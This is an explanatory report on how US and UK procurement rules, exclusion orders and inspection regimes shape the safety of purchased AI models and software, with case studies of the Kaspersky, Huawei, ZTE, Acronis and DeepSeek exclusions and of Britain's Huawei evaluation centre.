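# How Government and Company Purchasing Rules Govern the Safety of AI Models

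## How purchasing rules decide which AI models are used

Public procurement is how governments buy goods and services from outside suppliers. Most AI in public offices comes through procurement, because officials seldom build a system when they can license one. US senator Gary Peters said in 2023 that federal agencies had bought over half of their AI tools from commercial vendors. *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (2024) quotes that figure and adds that experts put the share even higher in states and cities. Procurement rules cover who may sell, what a supplier must show and what the contract must contain, and together these rules determine which models civil servants can use at work. Large companies apply similar checks to the software their staff use.

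Purchasing rules are unusually important in the United States because Congress has passed no general law on the safety of AI models. A 2026 executive order created a process for evaluating the most capable models before release, but explicitly did not create a mandatory licence. The procurement-law scholar Jessica Tillipman argued in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026) that agencies can still make the process compulsory by preferring or requiring suppliers that take part. The Pentagon is the federal government's largest buyer of technology, and *AI policy's new power center* (Axios, 2026) described how the Pentagon's contract requirements can become de facto rules outside the military.

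Governments have attached social conditions to their contracts for more than a century. In 1891 the British House of Commons resolved that government contractors should pay the going wages in their trade. The US Davis–Bacon Act of 1931 required locally prevailing wages on federal construction work. In 1965 President Johnson issued an executive order that barred federal contractors from discriminating in employment and required them to take affirmative action. Conditions that rest on an executive order can be imposed and reversed quickly. President Trump revoked Johnson's order in 2025, and his administration began requiring contractors to certify that they do not run certain diversity programmes.

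A purchase can also set policy when nobody attaches a condition to it. *Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) makes this argument using the case of Eric Loomis. A Wisconsin court sentenced him with the help of COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The case reached the state's supreme court, but no court could establish how the program took gender into account. Mulligan and Bamberger found no sign that the state had ever deliberated about this, and the supplier had apparently made the decision. They blamed a "procurement mindset", in which officials treat such a system as machinery and judge the purchase on price and fair competition. Usually only a losing bidder can challenge the result. Mulligan and Bamberger wanted officials to give expert reasons and hear from the public before adopting a system, as they would for any other policy decision.

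### From the supplier to the screen

A federal benefits agency that wants a language model to help its staff draft letters describes its need and usually invites competing proposals, though it may go straight to one company if no other can supply the product. Before awarding a contract to a company, the contracting officer, who has authority to sign for the government, must find that company "responsible". *Responsibility Determinations Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (Manuel, 2014) explains that responsibility is an attribute of the contractor, whereas price and qualifications are attributes of the bid. The officer considers the company's finances, integrity, organisation and technical skills, but the finding does not require a test of the model.

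The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the main rulebook for federal contracts. Part 40 of its current text, published as *FAR Overhaul*, bars certain products by the name of their maker, including Kaspersky software, TikTok, and telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. It also bars anything under an exclusion order issued through the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). The Secretary of Homeland Security issues these orders for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for the military, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence services. An agency that needs a barred product can ask the issuing official for a waiver, but it must give a compelling justification and describe any other measures it will take against the risk.

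An eligible company then needs a security authorization for its product, an official decision that the system is secure enough for government use. For a model that runs in a supplier's cloud, the usual route is FedRAMP, a programme that gives agencies a common security baseline so that they don't each have to repeat the analysis. FedRAMP began as White House guidance and became, in practice, a requirement for selling cloud services to the government. Congress later wrote it into law. Officials can sometimes bypass this stage. According to *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a commentary on the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, the strategy classed security authorizations and testing as "blockers" and set up a Barrier Removal Board with power to waive them.

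Next, the agency and the supplier must agree on contract terms, and either can stop the purchase by refusing them. The terms settle what the agency may do with the model, who may use the data and what the supplier must disclose. *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI* (Polsky and Doty, 2024) describes a public agency that was buying translation software and asked how accurate it was. The vendor withheld the figure as proprietary, although the agency needed it to compare rival bids. The federal government now has a stronger position when it buys language models. A clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs many government-wide contracts, took effect on 19 October 2026 and overrides conflicting supplier terms, as the law firm Wiley Rein reported in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

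Even after signing a contract for an AI model, an organisation may have to approve it before staff can use it. Many organisations keep an approved list, and staff need special permission to use anything not on it. *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) reported that agencies could have the company's Claude models for $1 per user until 31 October, but even at that price, each agency still had to clear the product for its own staff. *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026) described how San José's Digital Privacy Office sorts each request by risk. The office approves low-risk systems quickly. For a high-risk system, it carries out an impact assessment and requires the supplier to complete a structured fact sheet, which cybersecurity and privacy staff review before testing begins.

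The government can withdraw a model that its staff already use. Under the GSA clause, agencies may run automated assessments of a model and suspend its use at any time. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, noted that an earlier draft had allowed suspension only until the supplier fixed its performance problems. A new exclusion order can also apply to existing contracts. Once the office that uses the product decides that a contract must include the order, the contracting officer must modify the contract within six months or record why that was impossible. Political orders can take effect faster. In February 2026, President Trump told every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though a court later temporarily blocked the ban.

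### Three ways to buy the same model

How much an agency can demand depends heavily on the type of agreement. Tillipman compared the main types in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). The most common is a standard federal contract under FAR Part 12, which covers products already on sale to the public. Agencies must research the market and buy a commercial product wherever a suitable one exists, as the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog Notice & Comment explained. Part 12 also limits the government's power to impose requirements beyond what is customary in that market, so the supplier's ordinary terms are the starting point. If commercial customers do not normally receive a developer's safety test results, an agency has little basis for insisting on them.

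FAR Part 15 gives agencies more room to negotiate over transparency and oversight, but it is slower, and they tend to avoid it for AI. Many agencies instead order from GSA's schedule, a catalogue of contracts that GSA has already negotiated. The ordering agency accepts those terms and can change little. Under any FAR route, a contractor in a dispute normally has to keep working and seek compensation afterwards.

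An "other transaction" agreement is not governed by the FAR. Agencies use these agreements for research, prototypes and some production, and negotiate the terms with the supplier. In 2025 the Pentagon signed such agreements, worth up to $200 million each, with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. An agreement could require more testing than any standard contract, or no testing at all. The usual statute on contract disputes does not apply either, so the two sides must write any dispute procedure into the agreement. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) called the wider practice of setting AI rules through individual deals "regulation by contract" and judged it inadequate for questions such as domestic surveillance.

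An agency can also acquire a model as part of another company's product. An agency that already pays for Microsoft's office software may add Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, as a licence upgrade. The existing agreement then governs the AI, and adding AI terms would mean reopening the whole agreement. Claude reached classified military networks through Palantir's Maven Smart System. In such arrangements, the developer and the platform company may set their terms in a private contract to which the government is not a party. The agency can press Palantir for evidence about the model, but may have no direct claim on the developer, which holds that evidence.

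### Provenance, assurance and a test to tell them apart

The stages of a purchase mix two concerns, provenance and assurance. Provenance is who developed a model, in which country and under whose legal control. Assurance is evidence, preferably checked by someone other than the supplier, that a system behaves safely and securely. Ownership records and a company's address can settle most questions of provenance, but assurance requires testing the system itself, such as by counting the errors in a sample of benefits letters or trying to make the model reveal a claimant's data.

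Official rules often don't separate concerns about a supplier's country from concerns about the product itself. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's list of supply-chain risk information includes foreign ownership and the legal regime of the country where a supplier has its headquarters, as well as the security, authenticity and integrity of the product. An exclusion order could be based on either kind of concern.

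A purchasing rule is about safety rather than provenance if it would treat two suppliers differently when only their safety evidence differed. Suppose two companies come from the same country, have similar owners and charge the same price, but one has paid an independent laboratory to test its model and fixed what the laboratory found, while the other has tested nothing. A ban on a named country treats them alike, so it is a rule about provenance. A minimum score on an independent test would admit the first and might well stop the second. Evidence may influence the official who issues an exclusion order or grants a waiver, but a contracting officer who applies the order has no reason to look at test results.

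Certificates and supplier statements are harder to classify. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined the AI FactSheet, a form of 23 open questions that a coalition of US state and local governments gives to suppliers. Of 39 completed forms, 21 gave no performance results, including 18 that mentioned a performance measure without giving a number. The coalition mainly checks that a form is complete, so a supplier with careful test results and one with a vague paragraph can both pass. In practice the requirement does not separate them, even though the form's questions are about safety. The study also found agencies relying on established security certificates, such as those based on ISO standards. These distinguish between suppliers by how well they run their security, but no comparable certificate covers a model's behaviour or bias.

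A rule can fail this test and still be sensible. US supply-chain law addresses sabotage, hidden functions and stolen data, and a supplier that can plant a hidden function may also be able to conceal it during an evaluation. But a rule based only on origin gives a supplier that meets it no reason to test its model more thoroughly.

### Four ways a purchasing rule can affect safety

Exclusion is the bluntest purchasing rule. It removes a model from government systems, but whether that makes anyone safer depends on what the agency uses instead. If the benefits agency replaces a barred model with an untested one from an approved country, it may reduce the risk of foreign interference but send out more incorrect letters.

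A buyer can also ask suppliers for evidence. Tillipman distinguishes between a floor, which a supplier must meet to be eligible, and a scoring advantage, which improves a bid but is optional. She thinks the advantage is often more powerful at first, because suppliers start to change their behaviour before anyone has announced a requirement. Agencies may later turn the preference into a floor. Either approach improves safety only to the extent that the evidence is good and someone on the buyer's side can judge it, but most agency purchasing teams cannot assess an advanced model by themselves.

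Purchasing rules can reach subcontractors through a flow-down, a contract term that the main contractor must pass on to its own suppliers. The Department of Energy's 2026 clause on "unbiased AI principles", the Trump administration's standard for political neutrality in AI, flows down to subcontractors at every tier. Contractors have reason to pass obligations on even without such a term. If a main contractor certifies that it complies and a fault in its AI supply chain makes the certification untrue, it risks liability under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for government money. It may therefore require its suppliers to report incidents, cooperate with audits and limit their use of government data. As a result, a developer that has never signed a government contract can be bound by government terms. Those terms may have little to do with dangerous failures, as the Energy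 Department's clause shows.

Finally, other buyers may copy the rule. Section 508 of the US Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use. Suppliers had to document that their products complied, and other public bodies and companies began asking for the same documents. Many suppliers found it cheaper to make one accessible product than to keep a separate version for the government. Polsky and Doty expected AI suppliers to face similar pressure from cities and states, since firms do not want to build one system for Los Angeles and another for San Francisco.

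States copy one another's AI contracts on a large scale through cooperative purchasing, in which one state negotiates an agreement and others adopt it without running their own competition. More than four in five of the state AI contracts in a national dataset of over 600 came through a single platform of this kind, according to Kim and Kesari. Their own analysis of 215 contracts from California, Florida and Utah found that 77% of the provisions were boilerplate, while 5.3% dealt with transparency, 3.0% with cybersecurity and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. A state that adopts another's agreement also lacks any protections the first state failed to request, and the average contract in the national dataset ran for seven years.

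## Bans on Kaspersky, Huawei and other foreign suppliers

Before US officials had to decide about foreign AI models, they had excluded Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, and Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecommunications equipment, from federal purchasing. They based each exclusion on who controlled the supplier and did not have to show a fault in the product. Congress banned these companies by name. In December 2018 it passed the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), which lets officials exclude other suppliers by order.

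### Kaspersky

Kaspersky Lab is a cybersecurity company based in Moscow. US officials began to voice doubts about it in early 2017. At a Senate hearing, Marco Rubio asked the heads of six intelligence agencies whether they would install Kaspersky software on their own computers, and all six said no. In July the administration removed the company from a list of approved government software vendors (The Moscow Times, 2017).

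On 13 September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued a binding operational directive telling civilian agencies to remove Kaspersky software. Such directives are compulsory instructions to protect federal systems from a known or reasonably suspected threat. *BOD 17-01*, as published by the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, gave each agency 30 days to report which Kaspersky products it had found, on how many machines, and how it had searched. Within 60 days each agency had to submit a removal plan, including the costs, a timeline and any security functions it would lose. At 90 days it had to start removing the software, then report every 30 days until it finished. The directive set no final date for removal and no standard for the replacement products.

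The directive did not cover national security systems, some military and intelligence systems, or Kaspersky code inside other companies' products. In November a DHS official told Congress that about 15% of agencies had found some trace of the software.

That official, Jeanette Manfra, gave three reasons for the directive, which Judge David Tatel (2018) summarized for the federal appeals court in Washington in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security*. First, certain Kaspersky officials had ties to Russian intelligence. Second, Russian law allowed the intelligence agencies to compel the company's help and to intercept traffic crossing Russian networks. Third, all antivirus software has broad access to the computer it protects, so an attacker who controls it can do serious damage. DHS thought Russia could exploit that access "whether acting on its own or in collaboration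 with Kaspersky", so the risk would remain even if the company's staff were honest.

None of these reasons was a demonstrated flaw in the software. Kaspersky Lab noted in its later lawsuit that DHS officials had testified that there was no conclusive evidence that the company had ever facilitated a breach of government systems. In October 2017, after the directive, newspapers reported that Russian hackers had used Kaspersky software to find secret files on the home computer of a National Security Agency contractor. Kaspersky said its program had collected the files as suspected malware and that the company had then deleted them. Manfra's reasons did not depend on this episode.

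Kaspersky had about two months to dispute DHS's reasoning before the department made its decision final in December, but it could not change Russian law or the access that antivirus software needs.

Congress then imposed a broader ban in section 1634 of the defence act for 2018. From 1 October 2018, no part of the federal government could use any hardware, software or services that Kaspersky had developed or provided, even in part. Unlike the directive, the ban applied to national security systems, and it covered a wider range of products. It had no expiry date and no procedure for readmitting the company.

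### The 2018 appeals ruling

Kaspersky argued that section 1634 was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without a trial, which the US Constitution forbids. The government conceded that the law singled out Kaspersky, so the court had to decide whether the ban was a punishment. It mainly asked whether the burden on the company was so disproportionate to the stated aim that the aim must be a pretence.

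In November 2018 a three-judge panel ruled for the government on the Kaspersky ban. Judge Tatel described the ban as preventive. Experts had warned Congress that Russia could use the software to get into federal computers, and Congress did not have to wait for provable harm before acting. He called the law "no more than a customer's decision to take its business elsewhere", since it stopped only the government's own use and left everyone else free to buy the product.

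Kaspersky had proposed several milder measures. One was debarment, the ordinary procedure for barring an untrustworthy contractor, but Tatel answered that it stops only future contracts and would have left the installed software in place. He also thought a law with an expiry date would have protected federal systems less well. Kaspersky suggested letting agencies use its products if it stopped operating in Russia, but the court thought this merely exchanged one burden for another. Finally, the company proposed a general rule against any cybersecurity supplier with servers or business in Russia. The court replied that Congress could reasonably see Kaspersky's Russian ties as different in degree and kind from those of other suppliers, and could deal with the most urgent threat first.

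The court decided the case without a trial. It used the congressional hearings only to establish what Congress had been told, and did not examine whether the warnings were true. The ruling therefore gives Congress wide freedom to exclude a supplier because of a plausible risk, but it is poor evidence that Kaspersky's software was dangerous.

### The 2024 ban on sales

Private customers could still buy Kaspersky products until the Commerce Department banned most sales in June 2024. The ban was based on a 2019 executive order about technology from "foreign adversaries", not on a purchasing rule, and was the first prohibition under that authority, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Growing Technology Supply Chain Risks*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) explains in detail why the government would not accept a technical remedy.

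Kaspersky had much more opportunity to respond than it had in 2017. The Justice Department referred the case to the Commerce Department in August 2021. Commerce demanded documents, met the company twice and sent it a preliminary decision in October 2023. Kaspersky then proposed technical safeguards and changes to its US staffing and operations. It did not dispute that it had to comply with requests from the FSB, Russia's security service.

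The Bureau rejected all the proposals. It reasoned that changes in the US office would not remove the technical access of employees in Russia, and that the company's leaders could rewrite its internal data policies at any time. It also objected that none of the measures against misuse of customers' data was "completely effective", a standard that few suppliers of any nationality could meet. The Bureau's detailed reply is in a confidential appendix, so outsiders cannot tell how close any proposal came to being accepted. The published reasoning suggests that Kaspersky could have solved the problem only by cutting its US business off from its Russian operations.

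The Kaspersky ban stopped new sales on 20 July 2024 and stopped updates and resale on 29 September. Kaspersky announced in July that it would close its US business. The Commerce Department exempted the company's threat reports, training and purely informational consulting, although CISA describes the ban on its web page as having no exceptions.

### Huawei and ZTE

In October 2012, after a year-long investigation, the U.S. House Intelligence Committee concluded that it could not trust Huawei or ZTE, China's two largest makers of telecommunications equipment, to be free of Chinese state influence. It recommended keeping their equipment and components out of government systems, especially sensitive ones, and urged private network operators to look for other suppliers.

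The committee relied on interviews, a hearing and requests for documents, and did not set out to test the equipment. It complained that both companies had given poor answers about their links to the Chinese state and the Communist Party. The companies had offered to submit products for outside evaluation, but the committee doubted that an evaluator could find a deliberately hidden fault in such complex systems or vouch for the versions that operators later installed. Britain instead allowed Huawei equipment into its networks and relied on a dedicated testing centre to inspect it.

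The 2012 report had no legal force. Congress made exclusion compulsory in section 889 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2019, which became law in August 2018. It covers equipment from Huawei and ZTE and, for certain security uses, equipment from the radio maker Hytera and the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua.

Section 889 contains two bans. Since August 2019, agencies may not buy equipment or services that depend on the listed companies' products for a substantial or essential component. Since August 2020, they also may not contract with a company that itself uses such equipment, even if the use has nothing to do with government work. The first ban requires a firm that sells payroll software to an agency to check what it delivers, and the second requires it to check the routers in its own offices too, including those at a foreign branch that serves only private clients.

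The ban on using banned products therefore applies across a contractor's whole business. Wiley Rein's *FAR Council Proposes Consolidated Part 40 Framework* (2026) describes a proposal to clarify the ban's limits. For instance, an employee's use of a personal phone would not by itself count as use by the company. The main contractor would not have to impose this ban on its subcontractors, but it would have to impose the ban on selling such products.

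Neither ban is based on safety evidence, so a company could not get off the list by passing a test. The equipment's function matters mainly under an exception for devices that cannot redirect users' data traffic or read its contents. The Director of National Intelligence can grant waivers, which exempt the buyer but do not clear the supplier. Huawei challenged the section banning its equipment as a bill of attainder, but a federal judge in Texas dismissed the case in February 2020, relying heavily on the Kaspersky ruling.

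### Removing equipment from rural networks

Section 889 did not remove the equipment that telephone companies had already installed. Many small rural carriers had chosen Huawei or ZTE because the equipment was cheap, and some had paid for it with federal subsidies. In 2019 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) barred carriers from spending its subsidies on equipment from suppliers it considered a security threat. In March 2020 Congress ordered the FCC to create a programme to reimburse smaller carriers for removing and replacing such equipment.

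Removing the equipment cost far more than refusing to buy it in 2012 would have. Congress first provided $1.9 billion. In 2022 the FCC reviewed the carriers' applications and put the reasonable cost at $4.98 billion, so it could pay only about 40 cents per dollar of approved cost. Some carriers postponed the work, and others warned that they might have to shut down parts of their networks. Congress authorised the missing $3.08 billion in December 2024, twelve years after the House committee's warning, and carriers were still replacing equipment in 2025.

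The programme reduced two Chinese companies' access to US networks, but the public record does not show how many attacks this prevented. In late 2024 US officials disclosed that Chinese state hackers, in a campaign known as Salt Typhoon, had entered the networks of AT&T, Verizon and other large carriers. The hackers got in partly through known flaws in equipment from Western makers, including Cisco. Excluding Chinese suppliers did not protect networks whose operators failed to maintain equipment from permitted suppliers.

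### How an order under FASCSA works

FASCSA created a procedure for issuing exclusion orders, removal orders or both, so that each ban no longer needs a new statute. An exclusion order bars a supplier or product from new purchases, and a removal order requires agencies to take a product out of systems they already run. *Title 41* of the U.S. Code sets out the steps, and *Part 201-1* of the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) gives more detail.

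A case starts with the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a committee of agencies that includes DHS, the Pentagon, the FBI and the National Security Agency. The council can open a case on its own initiative, at an agency head's written request, or on information from anyone it finds credible. It looks for supply-chain risk, such as sabotage, hidden functions or the theft of data.

Like the FAR's list of factors, the regulation's list includes both foreign control and product security. It also includes the ability of the supplier or the government to reduce the risk. The council must carry out "appropriate due diligence", but this can consist of reading the available information and judging its reliability, and no step requires testing the product.

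If the council decides to recommend an order, it must summarise its risk assessment, including significant contrary information. It must also explain which less intrusive measures it considered and why they were not reasonably available. The supplier receives a confidential notice with the criteria and as much of the evidence as national security and law enforcement allow, and has 30 days to respond. The statute gives the council "sole and unreviewable discretion" over whether to tell the supplier what steps could get the recommendation withdrawn.

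The decision then goes to one of the three officials who can issue orders, depending on which agencies the order would cover. This official must review the recommendation and the supplier's reply, but the statute does not specify how strong the evidence must be. If all three issue orders that together cover the whole government, GSA and other agencies remove the supplier from their shared contracts. The official who issued an order must review it at least once a year and can withdraw it.

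Congress prohibited any order "based solely on the fact of foreign ownership". This limit may have little effect in practice. The regulation treats a country's laws, the location of a supplier's offices and the supplier's personal ties to officials as considerations separate from ownership, so an order based on foreign legal control would not be based solely on ownership.

A supplier has 60 days after notice of an order to petition the federal appeals court in Washington, the same court that ruled on Kaspersky. The U.S. Code gives that court exclusive jurisdiction, and a supplier cannot use a bid protest, the usual challenge to a contract award. The court can strike down an order that is arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. The judges work from the information that the official relied on, so they can overturn an order if the official ignored evidence in the file, but they do not investigate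 for themselves whether the product is safe.

FASCSA gives a supplier more chance to fix the problem than section 1634 does. A company could offer test results, move its update servers or change who controls them, and the council could then drop the case. Safety evidence can therefore affect the outcome, although the council does not have to ask for it or say how much would be enough.

The Act also allows a single agency to exclude a supplier from its own purchases, a power the Pentagon used against the American AI developer Anthropic in 2026. In *FAR Council Releases Multiple RFO Proposed Rules*, the law firm Hogan Lovells advises contractors to distinguish these agency decisions from the orders that follow a council recommendation.

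### What the contract clause requires

Orders apply to private companies through a contract clause, FAR 52.204-30, which appeared in December 2023. Under the FAR's *Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act Orders* (2023), a contractor may not supply a barred product to the government or use one in performing the contract. The clause covers cloud services, software and any device with embedded information technology. Its ban on use is narrower than the one in section 889. The National Law Review, a legal news site, pointed out that the ban applies only to work on the contract, not to the rest of the contractor's business.

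The contractor must search SAM.gov, the government's database for suppliers, for relevant orders and check for new ones at least every three months during the contract. The government can also list unpublished orders in its invitation to bid. If a new order might affect the contractor's supply chain, the contractor must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it has supplied or used anything the order covers. This means looking for information it already holds, and the clause expressly does not require an audit. A contractor that knows little about its software's components may therefore comply without discovering a barred one.

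If the contractor finds a barred product, it must report details including the supplier, the model number and any steps it has taken to reduce the risk within three business days. Within ten more business days, it must explain how it tried to keep the product out and what it will do differently. The duty to report applies even before the government has modified an existing contract to include a new order. The contractor must include the clause, except for the quarterly search requirement, in its subcontracts, and subcontractors must do the same in theirs.

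In June 2026 the FAR Council, which writes the federal purchasing rules, proposed to merge this clause with the clauses on Kaspersky, section 889 and several other bans. Contractors would have 72 hours to make a disclosure under any of these bans.

### The first order

The first public order under the Act came almost seven years after the Act itself. The Director of National Intelligence published it in September 2025 against Acronis AG, a Swiss company that sells cybersecurity and data protection products, according to Mayer Brown's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* (2025). The order bars the intelligence agencies from buying or using Acronis products and requires their removal from intelligence systems. Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025) reports that it had taken effect on 11 July and has no end date.

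GSA announced on 18 September that it had also removed Acronis products, which extended the order's effect beyond the intelligence agencies. According to the legal blog Inside Government Contracts, contractors to the affected agencies had to check whether they had supplied or used any Acronis products.

The National Law Review noted that the published order does not explain why the government excluded Acronis. The council may have found a weakness in the software, a foreign connection or both. Acronis may know more from its confidential notice, but its competitors cannot learn from the order what they should fix or avoid, and no one outside the process can tell what harm the order prevented. DHS used the same procedure in its July 2026 order against the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) reported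 that order after it was published in October.

### Legal control as a risk

Defenders of these bans can accept that a product is well made and has no known flaws, because their concern is that a hostile government could order the supplier to change it. A laboratory test covers only the version tested, so it offers no protection against later changes. The supplier's good intentions also offer little protection if the law of its own country requires it to obey.

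The Bureau of Industry and Security relied on this argument in 2024. It accepted that Kaspersky's software might protect individual customers, but asked whether Russia could use it against the United States. Kaspersky could withhold virus updates from selected users, or change the software so that it sent their data to Russia. It could also tell Russian hackers which American computers ran a vulnerable program, without changing its own code. Inspecting the source code beforehand would not rule out any of these.

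Kaspersky gave a harmless example of how much a supplier can do through updates when it left the American market. In September 2024 many US customers found that its software had replaced itself with another company's antivirus program, UltraAV. Kaspersky had arranged the transfer so that customers would keep some protection, but many said they had not expected it to install a new program without asking.

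The argument is strong for software of this kind, which runs with deep access and needs constant updates from its maker. It is weaker when the supplier has no connection to the product after delivery. The government can then refuse later versions, and the main remaining danger is something the supplier built in before delivery, which an inspector has some chance of finding.

The argument also covers a great many suppliers, because many technology companies have staff, servers or customers in countries whose governments can pressure them, as Kaspersky pointed out in court. Officials therefore have to judge which governments are likely to use their power and which products would do the most damage, and much of the evidence for those judgments is secret. Better engineering would not remedy an exclusion on this ground. The supplier would have to move its ownership, developers and update system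 out of the hostile government's reach, and Kaspersky's proposals to Commerce fell well short of that.

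## What happened when buyers demanded inspection or certification

A buyer that is unsure about a supplier can demand proof of safety instead of excluding the supplier. Britain did this with Huawei for a decade while US officials moved towards a ban. Other buyers have relied on certificates from official evaluators or on a signed statement from the supplier.

### Britain's inspection centre for Huawei

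In 2005 BT, a major British telephone company, chose Huawei to supply transmission equipment for its new national network. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, in *Foreign Investment in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013), found that officials had known of Huawei's interest since 2003 but did not tell ministers about the security concerns until 2006. In 2010 the government persuaded Huawei to open the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its inspectors, who were British and had to pass government security vetting.

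The centre started slowly. Inspectors needed Huawei's source code, the human-readable version of its software, but the company did not begin releasing all of it until March 2012. Network operators could also choose whether to use the centre, and only three of the five with Huawei equipment did. The committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself. It wanted the inspectors to work for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

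The UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013) reports that the National Security Adviser reviewed the centre and rejected replacing its inspectors, who were Huawei employees, with outsiders. As employees, the inspectors could see Huawei's code and talk to its engineers, while outsiders would have been hindered by the company's confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers. In 2014 the government created an oversight board chaired by a GCHQ official, with a Huawei executive as deputy. Each year the accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters, and government experts judged its technical work.

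In 2019 about 39 staff evaluated 42 individual products and four larger network systems, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020*. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that directed the work, wanted every relevant product evaluated at least once every two years. The inspectors normally sent their findings to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time, so the operators did not depend on Huawei to tell them about a flaw.

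The inspectors also had to establish that the source code they were inspecting matched the software in the network. Equipment runs machine instructions compiled from source code, so inspecting the source code is little use if those instructions were compiled from different code. The centre first tried to check this in 2011 but failed because Huawei's headquarters had sent only part of the code. By the end of 2019 it had confirmed a match for eight product builds, but each was a special project and not a routine output of Huawei's production process.

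Updates gave the inspectors more work. In 2019, Britain's four mobile operators were running five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and the inspectors had to analyse each one. Huawei also issued patches that changed a large part of a product. The company said all five versions belonged to one global product line, but the NCSC had no evidence of this, so it could not rely on inspections in other countries.

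### What the inspectors found

In its *2016 Annual Report*, the oversight board was satisfied that the arrangements had sufficiently reduced the risks to national security. In its report for 2017–18, it offered "only limited assurance", and it repeated that judgement in 2020. The board doubted whether Britain could manage the risk from Huawei's products in the long term, but it was not saying that the networks had become less secure.

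The inspectors found basic programming errors, weak cryptography and default passwords. Many products ran on an old operating system that was about to lose mainstream support. In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in Huawei's broadband equipment. Huawei patched them within the agreed time, but its engineers gave the repaired product a command that could switch off other protections. The NCSC attributed the defects to poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them.

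According to the *Annual Report 2021* of the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board, Huawei fixed the vulnerabilities that the centre reported during 2020, but the board saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software. Inspection led to many repairs without changing how the company wrote its code. Operators still learned about specific dangers that a ban would not have revealed.

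The findings do not show that Huawei's products were worse than its competitors', because nobody published a comparable study of Ericsson or Nokia. Officials chose to inspect Huawei because it is a Chinese company. The defence think tank RUSI noted in *The UK's New Way on Huawei* that Britain had potentially scrutinised Huawei's technology more than any other provider's.

### Why Britain still ordered removal

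In January 2020 the British government restricted Huawei's role in the country's networks but still thought it could manage the risk. In May the United States tightened its sanctions, cutting Huawei off from chips that depended on American technology. The NCSC expected Huawei either to fit unfamiliar processors into existing designs or to develop new chips with untested tools. Inspectors would have had far more to examine, and the NCSC warned they might never gain enough confidence in the new equipment.

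The sanctions also threatened the centre's work. The centre legally belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, which the sanctions covered, so Huawei might have been unable to send the centre's inspectors the affected products and designs. In November 2020 the centre moved into a separate company that was not on the sanctions list.

On 14 July 2020 the British government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and ordered operators to remove existing equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027, the law blog International Trade Compliance Update reported. The NCSC had advised against removing Huawei from every fixed and mobile network, because a rushed replacement would have created greater risks. The government justified the new policy by citing the inspectors' loss of confidence in future products, not a newly discovered back door. US officials had also pressed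 Britain to exclude Huawei, so the technical case may not fully explain the decision.

### Kaspersky's offer to open its code

Kaspersky began a transparency programme in 2017 and opened its first transparency centre in Zurich the following year. Governments and business customers can examine the company's source code, software updates and threat-detection rules at these centres. In *A shield of trust*, Kaspersky called itself the only major cybersecurity company to give outsiders access to its source code. The company runs the programme itself, and visitors do not issue a certificate that a buyer could rely on.

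Before the 2024 US sales ban, Kaspersky offered the Commerce Department a review of its software by independent experts. The company said the review was meant to show that the Russian government had no access to the software, according to TechRadar's *Kaspersky offered third-party review of code before ban from US markets*. The department rejected this offer and the company's other proposals.

Kaspersky's software was hard to review partly because its behaviour could change so quickly. The Bureau of Industry and Security pointed out that the software uses threat indicators to select suspicious files to send to the company, and that these indicators can change daily. A reviewer could approve the program one day and not know which files it would collect the next. Checking every update before release would solve this problem, but customers would wait longer for protection against new viruses.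 Britain had more time to review Huawei's updates, because operators could delay installing them on network equipment until the centre had tested them. The department also objected to Russian law, which no code review could change.

### The Orange Book

Inspection by a single customer is expensive, and a supplier may have to repeat it for the next one. Certification is meant to solve this by letting many buyers rely on one evaluation. The US Defense Department tried it in 1983 with the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book, which set security standards for computer systems.

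The book graded products from D, the lowest class, to A1. For a C2 rating, a system had to let users control access to their files, keep security records and prevent new files from exposing data left over from deleted ones. Classes B1 and above added mandatory labels, which the system itself used to keep secret information from people without clearance. A1 also required a formally verified design.

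Government evaluators examined each product rather than leaving the testing to vendors, but vendors had to pay for the staff and documents that the evaluators demanded. The National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency, published the results in an Evaluated Products List. The list showed buyers the relative security of each product, according to the center's *Trusted Product Evaluations*.

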